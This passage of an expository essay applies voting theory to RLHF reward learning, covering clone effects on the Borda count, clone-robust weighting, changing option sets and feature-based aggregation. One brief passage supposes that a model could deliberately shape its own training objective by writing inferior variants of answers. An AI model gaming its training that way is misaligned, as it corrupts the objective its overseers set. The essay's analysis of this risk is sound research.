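Suppose 60 of 100 voters prefer x to y and 40 prefer y to x. Someone then adds y′, a slightly worse version of y that everyone places directly below y. The Borda count gives these points:

| | x | y | y′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 voters: x, y, y′ | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| 40 voters: y, y′, x | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Total | 120 | 140 | 40 |

Without y′, x wins by 60 points to 40. With it, y wins, although nobody has changed their mind about x and y. Each further such copy adds a point to y's lead on each of the 40 ballots and leaves x's lead on the other 60 unchanged. With k copies, y wins if the minority multiplied by k + 1 is larger than the majority. Nine copies overturn a majority of 90 to 10, and 99 copies overturn 99 to 1.

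Modified IIA permits this because y′ comes between y and x on 40 ballots. It rules out vote splitting, as when Rubio took first-place votes from Kasich, but it doesn't stop y's supporters from adding inferior versions of their favourite to the list.

Copies also undermine Maskin's reason for inferring strength of preference from a ballot. As with the flawed copy in Scenario 3, the position of y′ on a ballot reflects only its similarity to y, but the Borda count still gives a voter who submits y, y′, x twice as much influence over the comparison between x and y as a voter who submits x, y, y′.

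### Independence of clones

Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, proposed a condition that deals with copies and demands much less than IIA. Options are clones if every voter ranks them next to one another, with no other option in between. Voters may disagree about the order of the clones themselves. Independence of clones requires two things when one clone leaves the list:

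- An option outside the set of clones wins afterwards exactly when it won before.
- One of the remaining clones wins afterwards exactly when some clone won before.

Like menu consistency, this condition applies when the list of options changes but everyone's preferences stay fixed. A rule that meets it can still respond to any third option that isn't a copy, so it can be satisfied together with all of Arrow's conditions except IIA.

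Instant-runoff voting satisfies it. In the example, y′ has no first-place votes and is eliminated first, and x then beats y by 60 to 40. When this method eliminates a clone, that clone's votes go to another clone if one is left, because those voters all rank one next. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer prove that among rules that repeatedly score the options and eliminate the weakest, only instant-runoff voting satisfies an independence-of-clones property. Eliminating the option with the lowest Borda score, for example, violates it.

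Ranked pairs satisfies the condition for a different reason. Clones have the same majorities for and against them against each outsider, so adding a clone repeats existing majorities without making any larger. Tideman's original version had a small set of exceptions. *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule* (Zavist and Tideman, 1989) removed them with a special tie-breaking rule. Split Cycle and Schulze's rule, which compares chains of majorities by their weakest link, are also independent of clones. Adding up ratings is too, as long as people don't adjust their ratings when the list changes.

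Plurality voting, the Borda count and Kemeny's rule all fail. On the 23 ballots from earlier, Kemeny's rule ranks the options B, C, A, which overrules only the one-vote majority for A over B. Suppose the list had contained eight versions of B, which all the voters ranked together in the same order. Ranking the versions of B first, then C, then A would overrule eight one-vote majorities, for a total margin of eight. Ranking A first, then the versions of B, then C would overrule only the majority for C over A, which has a margin of seven. Kemeny's rule would therefore choose A, while ranked pairs would still choose a version of B.

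### When the copies are not perfect

Two options are clones only if no voter ranks another option between them. Delemazure found no perfect clones in 1,070 Scottish local elections, although parties often ran several candidates in the same ward. He therefore measures how close two options are to being clones by the share of voters who rank something between them.

No rule that follows the majority when there are two options can extend Tideman's full guarantee to near-clones, however near they are. Delemazure's proof needs only three options. With 1,001 voters, it looks like this:

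| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 500 | a, b, c |
| 500 | c, b, a |
| 1 | a, c, b |

Here b and c are perfect clones, and only one of the 1,001 voters separates a from b. If a wins, removing a should make b the winner, but c beats b by 501 votes to 500. If b or c wins, removing b should leave c as the winner, but a beats c by 501 to 500. The guarantee therefore fails whichever option wins.

A weaker version requires only that at least one of the two near-clones can be removed without changing whether a near-clone wins or, if neither does, which other option wins. With three options and a single winner, ranked pairs always meets this requirement, and instant-runoff voting meets it if at most a third of voters separate the pair. With four or more options, both rules can fail, however few voters separate the pair. Delemazure leaves open whether any sensible rule does better.

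These rules do much better on real ballots than the theorems guarantee. In the deliberations, Delemazure took pairs of statements that only one of the five people had separated and removed each statement in turn. The result met Tideman's requirement in 85 per cent of cases under instant-runoff voting and 83 per cent under ranked pairs, but only 73 per cent under plurality and 71 per cent under the Borda count. For near-clones in the Scottish elections, it did so in 94 per cent of cases under instant-runoff voting and ranked pairs, and 84 per cent under plurality and the Borda count. Choosing a rule that handles perfect clones therefore seems to help with imperfect ones, though it doesn't always work.

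### Why ordinary reward learning fails

In RLHF, nobody ranks all the responses, so clones can't be identified from complete ballots. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) instead defines clones by the responses themselves. Each response is represented as a point in a space of features, such as its embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a text. Two responses are approximate clones if their points are close together.

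A reward-learning method is robust to approximate clones if, for any set of responses and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a response within ε of an existing one changes no existing response's reward by more than δ. The new response and its neighbour must also receive rewards within δ of each other. The definition assumes that the comparison data match the population's true preferences, because otherwise a new response might change the rewards just by adding data. It is stricter than Tideman's condition in one respect, because it limits changes to every existing response's reward and not just to which response wins.

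Standard reward learning fails even with an exact copy. Procaccia and colleagues consider three groups of annotators:

- 40 per cent rank the responses a, b, c.
- 30 per cent rank them c, a, b.
- 30 per cent rank them b, c, a.

Annotators make mistakes, but they choose a response over the one ranked just below it about 91 per cent of the time, and over the one two places below it about 99 per cent of the time. The table shows how often each response wins, counting a comparison with itself or its copy as half a win.

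| Response | Against a | Against b | Against c | Total | Total with a copy of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 64% | 45% | 159 | 204 |
| b | 36% | 50% | 64% | 150 | 214 |
| c | 55% | 36% | 50% | 141 | 191 |

Since a standard reward model ranks responses by Borda score, a has the highest reward before the copy is added and b has the highest afterwards. The copy gives every response another opponent like c, and b beats c more often than a does. Response c stays last. As the number of copies grows, the ranking depends increasingly on how often each response beats c.

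A developer can often find and merge exact copies before training, but it is harder to decide how to treat two replies that make the same point in different words.

### Weighting responses by uniqueness

Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses in crowded parts of the space. The weight of a response is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. In a square with responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy of the last response is added at (0.9, 1), the two together have a weight of 0.42, and the weights of the other two fall to 0.34 and 0.24. The near-copy has most of the pair's weight, but this hardly matters if people judge the two alike.

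Training then multiplies each comparison's part of the loss by the weights of both responses. The fitted rewards rank responses by a weighted Borda score,

Σ w(z) · P(y ≻ z), summed over all responses z,

where w(z) is the weight of z. In the example with three groups of annotators, suppose a, b and c each have a weight of one third. A copy of c shares c's third, so it doesn't change anyone's score, and a stays ahead of b. If all responses are equally unique to begin with, the weighted method gives the same rewards as the standard one.

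The main theorem is that the weighted method is robust to approximate clones. The proof connects the old data to the new in three steps. First, adding a near-copy of a response barely changes the weights of the other responses. Second, splitting a response's weight between two exact copies changes nothing. Third, replacing the exact copy with a near-copy barely changes how often people prefer it to other responses. The new loss function is therefore almost the same as the old one, and a penalty on large rewards keeps its minimum from moving much.

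The theorem assumes that no annotator's valuation can change faster than a fixed multiple of the distance between responses, so people must choose between very close copies almost at random. The example with 60 and 40 voters doesn't fit this assumption if y′ is extremely close to y, because everybody still prefers y. If x has half the weight and y and y′ have a quarter each, y still wins, with a weighted score of 0.575 against 0.55 for x. If people chose between y and y′ at random, y would score only 0.45 and lose, but it would also lose under the standard method. The weighting therefore doesn't protect against a copy with a small flaw that everyone notices, such as one wrong number in an otherwise identical reply.

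### The Paris experiment

Procaccia and colleagues also tested their method on the prompt "Describe Paris". They had GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, write descriptions that focused on food, art or romance. They also used the model to simulate the annotators, who came in three types with different interests. The largest type, 40 per cent of the population, really liked romance, was mildly interested in art and very uninterested in food. The other two followed the same cyclical pattern as the example with a, b and c.

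In one experiment, reward models were trained on two datasets of 1,000 comparisons each. In the first, each description was equally likely to be about food, art or romance. The second added "restaurants" as a fourth topic, so about half the descriptions were about eating. With standard training, romance had the highest average reward in the first dataset and art had the highest in the second. With the weighted method, the average rewards were about the same in both.

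The experiment shows that the failure can occur with neural networks and real text, where each response appears in only one comparison. It doesn't show how common the failure is. Procaccia and colleagues chose preferences that would produce it, and they acknowledge that ordinary descriptions of Paris would probably not fall into such separate categories. No human judged any of the descriptions. The theorem also assumes many comparisons of every pair, which this dataset didn't have. Procaccia and colleagues suggest getting closer to that assumption by grouping similar responses and treating each group as one option.

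### Who decides what counts as similar?

The weights depend on a measure of similarity that somebody has to choose. "Take two tablets" and "take ten tablets" differ by one word but have very different consequences. A reply and its translation into French share hardly any words but give the same advice. A measure that groups replies by topic might count ten essays for and against a tax as near-copies, whereas one that groups them by conclusion would separate the two sides. Halpern and colleagues conclude that the method replaces the work of finding duplicates with the work of specifying when responses count as close.

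The developer must also choose the space of possible responses. For the Paris experiment, Procaccia and colleagues used a cube in embedding space and report similar results with other choices. But many points in such a cube may not correspond to any reply that a person would write, so a bizarre reply with no near neighbours could receive a large weight because the space around it is empty. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud, 2025) proposes general requirements for weights that copies cannot distort and a way to construct such weights in Euclidean space, but this approach still requires a measure of distance.

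Reweighting may also reduce welfare. Oko and colleagues found that RLHF can lose much more welfare when the responses people compare differ from those the starting model tends to produce. Giving less weight to the model's most common kinds of answer could create that mismatch. Nobody appears to have measured this trade-off.

Maximal lotteries withstand exact copies without a measure of similarity, because the copies share the probability that the original would have had. They also resist the inferior copy in the example with 60 and 40 voters, where x beats both y and y′ and so wins with certainty. But Halpern and colleagues note that a near-copy can still change the lottery, however close it is to the original. Suppose 501 of 1,000 people prefer y to x, so the lottery picks y. Someone then adds a rewording of x that two of those 501 prefer to y and that most people like slightly better than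 x. The rewording beats y by 501 to 499, so the lottery switches to it completely, and the substance of the answer changes because two people reacted to a change of wording.

Any rule that always follows the majority, even when it wins by a single vote, has this problem. Delemazure suggests looking for randomised rules that limit how much a near-clone can change another option's chance of winning, with the limit depending on how close the clones are.

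### Choosing the options to influence the result

Someone can also add copies on purpose. Voting theorists call attempts to change a result by altering the election itself "control". In 1992, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick studied a chair who knows how everyone will vote and tries to make a particular candidate win, for example by adding candidates from a given pool. They asked how hard it is to work out which candidates to add. Under some voting rules, adding candidates can never achieve the chair's aim, and under others it can, but finding the right candidates is NP-hard.

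Computational difficulty gives little protection against someone who can write new options. Under the Borda count, they can help their favourite by adding slightly worse versions of it, without knowing how anyone will vote. A language model can write a hundred inferior versions of a reply in minutes, whereas each copy in an election has to be a real person who is willing to stand.

Several groups of people contribute to the options in RLHF. Procaccia and colleagues mention that crowdworkers choose the conversation topics at Anthropic and language models usually write the answers for ChatGPT. Developers then decide which responses to keep. In the published version of their paper, Procaccia and colleagues name adversarial manipulation and accidental repetition as reasons a dataset may be unbalanced.

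When annotators compare a model's own responses, the model helps determine its future objective, even without intending to. If it often writes bad versions of one answer but rarely of another, the good version of the first answer will win more of its comparisons and receive a higher reward. A model that could predict how its responses would affect its training could exploit this deliberately.

Uniqueness weighting makes it harder to gain from adding many nearly identical replies. But someone who understands the similarity measure can make the inferior replies different enough to count as separate, each with its own weight. The favoured reply then still gains from easily beating each one.

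Rules that always choose a Condorcet winner are harder to manipulate by adding options. If x beats every other option by majority vote, a new option can replace it only by beating or tying x. Replacing x with something most people prefer hardly looks like an abuse. But when replies differ in several respects, almost every reply loses a majority vote to some other possible reply, so a patient supplier can usually find one that beats the current winner and may find one that also serves the supplier's own purposes. Leaving options out is even easier, because no voting rule can choose a reply that isn't on the list.

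## What happens when the options change after the objective is fixed?

Options also change when nobody is trying to influence the result. Developers replace one language model with another that writes differently, users make new kinds of requests, and training makes some replies common and others rare. A reward model may then have to rank replies unlike any that annotators compared, while its scores still reflect replies the current model no longer writes.

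### The number of options and the mix of options

The large number of possible responses is not much of a problem for the Borda count. A response's Borda score is an average over the comparison distribution, and a sample can estimate that average well no matter how many responses the distribution covers. With 100 sampled responses, the standard error of the gap between two Borda scores is at most 5 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is at most 0.5. Adding one response to a pool of 10,000 shifts the gap by at most 0.01 percentage points.

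A change in the mix of responses is more serious. Of the five voters from before, two rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Suppose green makes up a share g of the comparison options, and red and blue make up the rest. Halpern and colleagues treat a comparison of a response with itself as a tie, which counts as half a win.

Against green, red wins 100 per cent of comparisons and blue wins 60 per cent, which puts red 40 points ahead. Against red, red scores 50 per cent and blue 60. Against blue, red scores 40 per cent and blue 50. Red is 10 points behind in both of these cases, so its overall lead over blue is

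0.4g − 0.1(1 − g) = 0.5g − 0.1.

The order of red and blue flips when g is 20 per cent. Red leads by 6.7 points if green makes up a third of the pool, but blue leads by 5 points if green makes up a tenth. How red and blue divide the remainder makes no difference. Suppose a developer collects comparisons from two versions of a model, one that outputs "green" a third of the time and one that outputs it a tenth of the time. The two resulting reward models would rank red and blue in opposite orders, although both rely on the same five people, whose preferences haven't changed.

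The definition also limits how much a change in the pool can shift a gap. The gap between x and y is the average, over the responses in the pool, of how much better x does than y against each one. That difference always lies between −1 and 1, so it can vary by at most 2 from one response to another. Moving a share d of the pool's weight from some responses to others therefore shifts the gap by at most 2d.

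The limit falls to d if each person's preferences form a consistent ranking. Someone who prefers x to y also prefers x to everything they rank below y, so for that person x does at least as well as y against any third response. The reverse holds for someone who prefers y to x. Replacing one response with another can therefore change each person's contribution to the gap between x and y by at most 1, so a 10-point gap can't reverse if less than a tenth of the pool changes.

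The 20 per cent threshold and the bound are calculated from the definition, not measured on real data. Both assume a reward model that can score each response freely. The bound is useful when a developer adds a few new comparisons to a large dataset. If a new model's responses replace the whole pool, d can be close to 1, and the bound then guarantees almost nothing.

### One ranking for every menu, or a new vote on each

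A developer who expects the options to change can rank a comprehensive set once and always choose the highest-ranked option available, or hold a new vote on each set of available options, counting only those options. Amartya Sen discussed these two versions of the Borda count in 1977 as the broad and narrow Borda rules.

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the two rules disagree. One voter ranks five options x, u, v, y, w and another ranks them y, w, x, u, v. Over all five options, x gets 6 Borda points and y gets 5, but without u and v, y gets 3 and x gets 2.

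| Available options | Broad rule chooses | Narrow rule chooses |
|---|---|---|
| u, v, w, x, y | x | x |
| w, x, y | x | y |
| x, y | x | x and y tie |

The narrow rule is inconsistent here. It ranks x above y when u and v are available, and y above x when they are not, although neither u nor v would have won. The broad rule always ranks x above y, but only because somebody put u and v in the reference set. If the set had contained only w, x and y, the rule would always have ranked y above x.

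The same thing can happen under any scoring rule that gives more points for each higher place, not only the Borda count. In an example from *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022), one voter ranks the options a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a. b finishes above a under all of these rules, but if c is unavailable, a and b tie.

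The two rules satisfy different sets of Arrow's conditions. Under the narrow rule, the choice from a menu depends only on people's preferences among the options on it, and a choice between two options is a majority vote. However, the rule's choices don't follow a single ranking. The broad rule's choices do, but that ranking depends partly on people's opinions about unavailable options. Peitler and Schlag found the same dilemma when they scaled ratings from 0 to 1.

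A trained reward model resembles the broad rule. Developers fit it once, and when it later scores a few candidate replies, the order of any two doesn't depend on the others. The comparison data serve as the reference set, though developers rarely choose them for that purpose.

Conitzer and colleagues propose something closer to the narrow rule. In the most radical version, the developer does not fine-tune the language model. For each prompt, the system generates many candidate replies, simulates how a representative group of people would rate each one, and returns the winner of a vote among the simulated people. With 20 candidates and 100 simulated people, it has to predict 2,000 ratings per prompt.

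The candidates in such a vote are a random sample, so the same question can lead to different menus. Suppose the language model outputs red, green and blue equally often, and the simulated people are the five voters from the colour example. If the system uses the Borda count and treats copies of a colour as ties, red wins when more than a fifth of the batch is green. Red fails to win outright roughly 30 per cent of the time with ten candidates, and less than 1 per cent of the time with 100. With a large batch, the narrow rule therefore behaves like a broad one whose reference set is the model's current output. If a new version of the model outputs green less often, the answer may change to blue.

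A rule that always picks a Condorcet winner would choose blue from every batch that contained it. Its choices could still be inconsistent when majorities form a cycle. On the earlier 23 ballots, for instance, Kemeny's rule chooses B when the options are A, B and C, but A when the options are only A and B.

Adding up the simulated ratings would avoid these contradictions if each reply's rating did not depend on the other replies in the batch. But it might, because in one version of the proposal by Conitzer and colleagues, the model that predicts ratings takes the whole set of candidate replies as input. They also expect its predictions to hold only if the people, prompts and replies come from the same distribution as its training data. A new vote therefore leaves out old replies, but the system still relies on old data to predict how people would vote.

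### Voting on features

Another way to handle new options is to learn what people care about. If a person's preferences depend on a few features, such as accuracy and politeness, a developer can estimate how much weight that person gives each feature and use the weights to score options that nobody has compared.

Noothigattu and colleagues built such a system for a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. Each option is a list of features, including how many people would die and how old they are. The data came from the Moral Machine website, where about 1.3 million visitors made more than 18 million choices between two accidents, or about 14 each. The method learns a model of each voter's preferences and then combines these models into one summary model. When the car faces a dilemma, the summary model predicts how people would rank the available options, and a voting rule picks one.

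Cars would face many different menus, so Noothigattu and colleagues want the choices to be stable. If a menu shrinks but some of its winners remain, stability requires exactly those winners to win on the smaller menu. This is a form of menu consistency that allows for ties. They warn that without it, the system might make "glaringly inconsistent choices".

The example with u, v, w, x and y shows that the Borda count is not stable in general, but Noothigattu and colleagues prove that both it and Copeland's rule are stable under two standard models of preference. In both models, each option has a typical utility, and a person's actual utility for it is the typical utility plus independent random noise with the same distribution for every option. If a has a higher typical utility than b, then any ranking with a above b is at least as probable as the same ranking with a and b swapped. This gives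 a at least as high an expected Borda score as b, whichever other options are available, so the option with the highest typical utility always wins.

Fioravanti and colleagues extend this result to other voting rules and other kinds of noise. For several majority-based rules, including Kemeny's, transitive majority preferences are enough.

The stability in these theorems comes from the preference model, which the five voters in the colour example don't fit. Under either of the two standard models, if one colour beats another more than half the time, it must do at least as well as that other colour against every third colour. Blue beats red 60 per cent of the time but does worse than red against green, so a single summary model has to misrepresent at least one of these results.

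Most of the aggregation therefore happens in the summary step, before anyone applies a voting rule. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the option with the highest typical utility is among the winners under any rule that treats voters alike and options alike and never penalises an option for rising in someone's ranking. The Borda count and plurality voting would both choose it. Three voting rules chose three different winners on the 23 ballots, but the choice of rule hardly matters once the summary model has removed that kind of disagreement.

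In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with a non-profit organisation in the United States whose volunteers take donated food to other organisations. The people affected built models of their own views, and those models voted on their behalf. The researchers kept each person's model separate and combined the votes using the Borda count.

*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024), which reuses the data, describes models of 18 people, including donors, volunteers, recipients and staff. Any of hundreds of organisations may receive a donation, and the models score them on eight features, such as travel time, local poverty and the number of weeks since the last donation. Four features, including travel time, can change from one donation to the next, while the others describe the organisation or its neighbourhood. The system therefore often scores new options, and no one has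 to vote again.

Learning from features doesn't remove the dependence on other options if the final vote is a Borda count. Suppose three participants care only about how close an organisation is, and two care only about need. They score three organisations as follows, with higher numbers for closer or needier ones:

| Organisation | Closeness | Need | Borda points, with C | Borda points, without C | Total utility |
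|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 33 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 28 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 2 | – | 21 |

The rankings have the same pattern as those of the three colours. If C is closed that day, the Borda count sends the food to B instead of A, even though C would not have received it if it were open. Adding everyone's utilities favours A whether or not C is open, but only if a point of closeness matters as much to one person as a point of need does to another.

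### The impact-space model

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, develop this additive approach for a model that answers many queries. Each query offers two actions, x and y. Let α be the features of x minus those of y, and let θ_n be the weights that person n gives those features. If the model chooses x instead of y, person n gains α·θ_n, which is the sum of the differences after each is multiplied by its weight.

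If the model chooses x with probability p, person n's expected gain over a coin toss is

(p − 1/2)(α·θ_n).

Wojtowicz and colleagues call the average of (p − 1/2)α over all queries the model's impact. Multiplying this single list of numbers by a person's weights gives that person's average welfare, so a developer can compare models by their impacts without working out how each internal parameter affects each person.

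Suppose the developer wants to maximise a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Let θ̄ be the average of everyone's θ_n, with the same weights. Each query then contributes (p − 1/2)(α·θ̄) to the total. This is largest if the model always chooses x when α·θ̄ is positive and y when it is negative. Changing p on one query does not affect the contribution of any other, so the best answer to each query depends only on its two actions and θ̄, not on which other queries users send.

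One set of parameters can approximate all of these answers as closely as the developer likes. The framework assumes that the model chooses x with probability σ(α·θ), where σ is the logistic function and θ is the model's own list of weights. If θ is a large multiple of θ̄, this probability is close to 1 or 0 for every query where α·θ̄ is not zero.

Standard RLHF offers no such guarantee. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that when training and deployment involve the same mix of queries, an RLHF-trained model has the same total impact as one that answers each query by copying a random annotator. Only the total has to match, so the model can copy annotators too often on one query and too rarely on another if the errors cancel out. If the mix changes, retraining may produce different parameters and different answers to the same queries.

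Other objectives within the framework also bring back the dependence on other queries. For example, a developer might require that nobody does worse overall than if the model answered at random. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the best model under this requirement still maximises a weighted sum, but with extra weight on the people the requirement protects. The amount of extra weight depends on the mix of queries.

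Suppose Ann gains 2 and Ben loses 1 whenever the model chooses x over y. On another kind of query, Ben gains 1 if the model chooses v over w, and Ann doesn't care. Without a floor, the model should always choose x, because Ann gains more than Ben loses. With the floor, the answer depends on how common the second kind of query is:

| Share of queries about v and w | How often the model should choose x |
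|---|---|
| 1/2 | Always |
| 1/4 | 2/3 of the time |
| 0 | 1/2 of the time |

In the first row, Ben's gains from v make up for his losses from x. As queries about v and w become rarer, the model has to choose x less often to keep him from losing overall, even though nobody's view of x and y has changed. The queries about v and w are relevant in a way that green may not be, because they determine how well Ben fares overall. A developer who cares about how welfare is distributed may therefore not want each answer to be independent of the others.

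Wojtowicz and colleagues also applied the framework to people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model replies. In the data on kidneys and food donations, people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences but differed in strength. When people agree on direction, they rank options in much the same way, so the voting rule matters less. In the other two datasets, people also disagreed about direction. For the language model replies, which 2,387 annotators had compared, the model that maximised total welfare left some people worse off than random answers would have.

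These tests show how each method distributes welfare, but not what happens when the options change, because Wojtowicz and colleagues used the observed queries as the deployment distribution. The claim that each answer is independent of the other options depends on the mathematics, which assumes that utilities are linear in the chosen features and comparable between people, and that people's estimated weights stay the same when new options appear.

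### Options unlike any that people have judged

A new option may combine familiar features in a new way. For example, a reply may be both more accurate and ruder than any that annotators saw. Linear weights give it a definite score, but whether that score is right depends on what the earlier comparisons revealed.

Suppose that in the training data, each extra unit of detail in a reply came with one extra unit of accuracy, and people preferred replies with more of both. The data might show that one more unit of each is worth 1 point in total, but not how to divide that point between them. A capable model then writes a reply with one more unit of detail and one less unit of accuracy. If all of the value comes from detail, the reply gains 1 point. If all of it comes from accuracy, the reply loses 1 point. Both sets of weights fit the old comparisons perfectly, and collecting more comparisons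 of the same kind would not show which set is right.

Preferences may also stop being linear outside the range that annotators have compared. Annotators who compare answers of 50 to 300 words may prefer longer ones throughout that range, but the developer can infer little from this about an answer of 3,000 words. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that their framework requires utility to be linear only in the chosen features, which can include nonlinear functions of simpler attributes and interactions between them. A developer could add a feature for excessive length, but would have to think of it first and have training data with answers long enough to estimate its weight.

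The hardest case is a new option that differs from the others in a way no feature describes. For example, the eight features in the food donation data don't include refrigeration. If an organisation without a refrigerator joined the list, the models would give it the same score as an otherwise identical one with a refrigerator, even if every participant thought the difference mattered. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that if the features omit aspects of people's preferences, their guarantees apply only to the approximation of those preferences.

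Such gaps would matter more with an AI system far more capable than current ones. It could create options that no current system or person could, such as a new medical treatment or way of running an economy, and people may have no settled preferences about them until someone explains the consequences. If it searches a huge number of options for the highest score, it is also likely to find ones that score well only because the weights are wrong. The independence theorem would still hold, because each answer would depend only on its own features and the average weights, but consistent answers across menus are not much use if the weights no longer reflect what people want.

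The Borda count with a fixed reference set has a different weakness in that it can violate weak Pareto when it compares new replies. It can score a new reply by how often people prefer it to the old replies in the set, without changing the order of any old replies. But if everyone prefers two new replies to everything in the set, both score 100 per cent and tie, even if everyone also prefers one of them to the other. They tie because the set contains no reply that ranks between them.

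Adding the new replies to the reference set breaks the tie, but it also changes the comparison distribution for every other reply. If everyone ranks the new replies above all the old ones, the gaps between old replies narrow but their order stays the same. The order of two old replies can reverse when some people rank a new reply between them, as two of the five voters do with green. Developers must choose between keeping the old reference set, which cannot distinguish the best new options, and updating it, which may reorder old options.

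Some evidence suggests that choosing better comparisons can help with unfamiliar options. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) requires a reward model to respect unanimity on every possible comparison, including those absent from the training data. The paper assumes that the preferences being aggregated, whether they come from people or principles, are linear in a fixed set of features, so a preference between two options depends only on the direction of the difference between them. Under suitable assumptions, it proves that a linear reward model meets the unanimity requirement if the training comparisons cover all directions evenly and the differences are all the same size.

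This works for the Bradley–Terry loss because of symmetry. When comparisons cover all directions evenly, each voter pulls the fitted weights towards their own and in no other direction. The fitted weights are then a positive mixture of all the voters' weights, so any change that every voter likes raises the score. The comparisons were far from even in the earlier example about detail and politeness, where the fitted model's ranking went against every voter's preference.

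Hollender and Kraiczy show that even a model fitted to this ideal dataset can contradict the majority ranking when one exists. Developers would also struggle to collect such data, since many directions in a space of features correspond to no pair of replies that anyone could write. The theorem covers only new positions within a fixed set of features, so if an AI produces options that differ in some other way, developers have to ask people about them.
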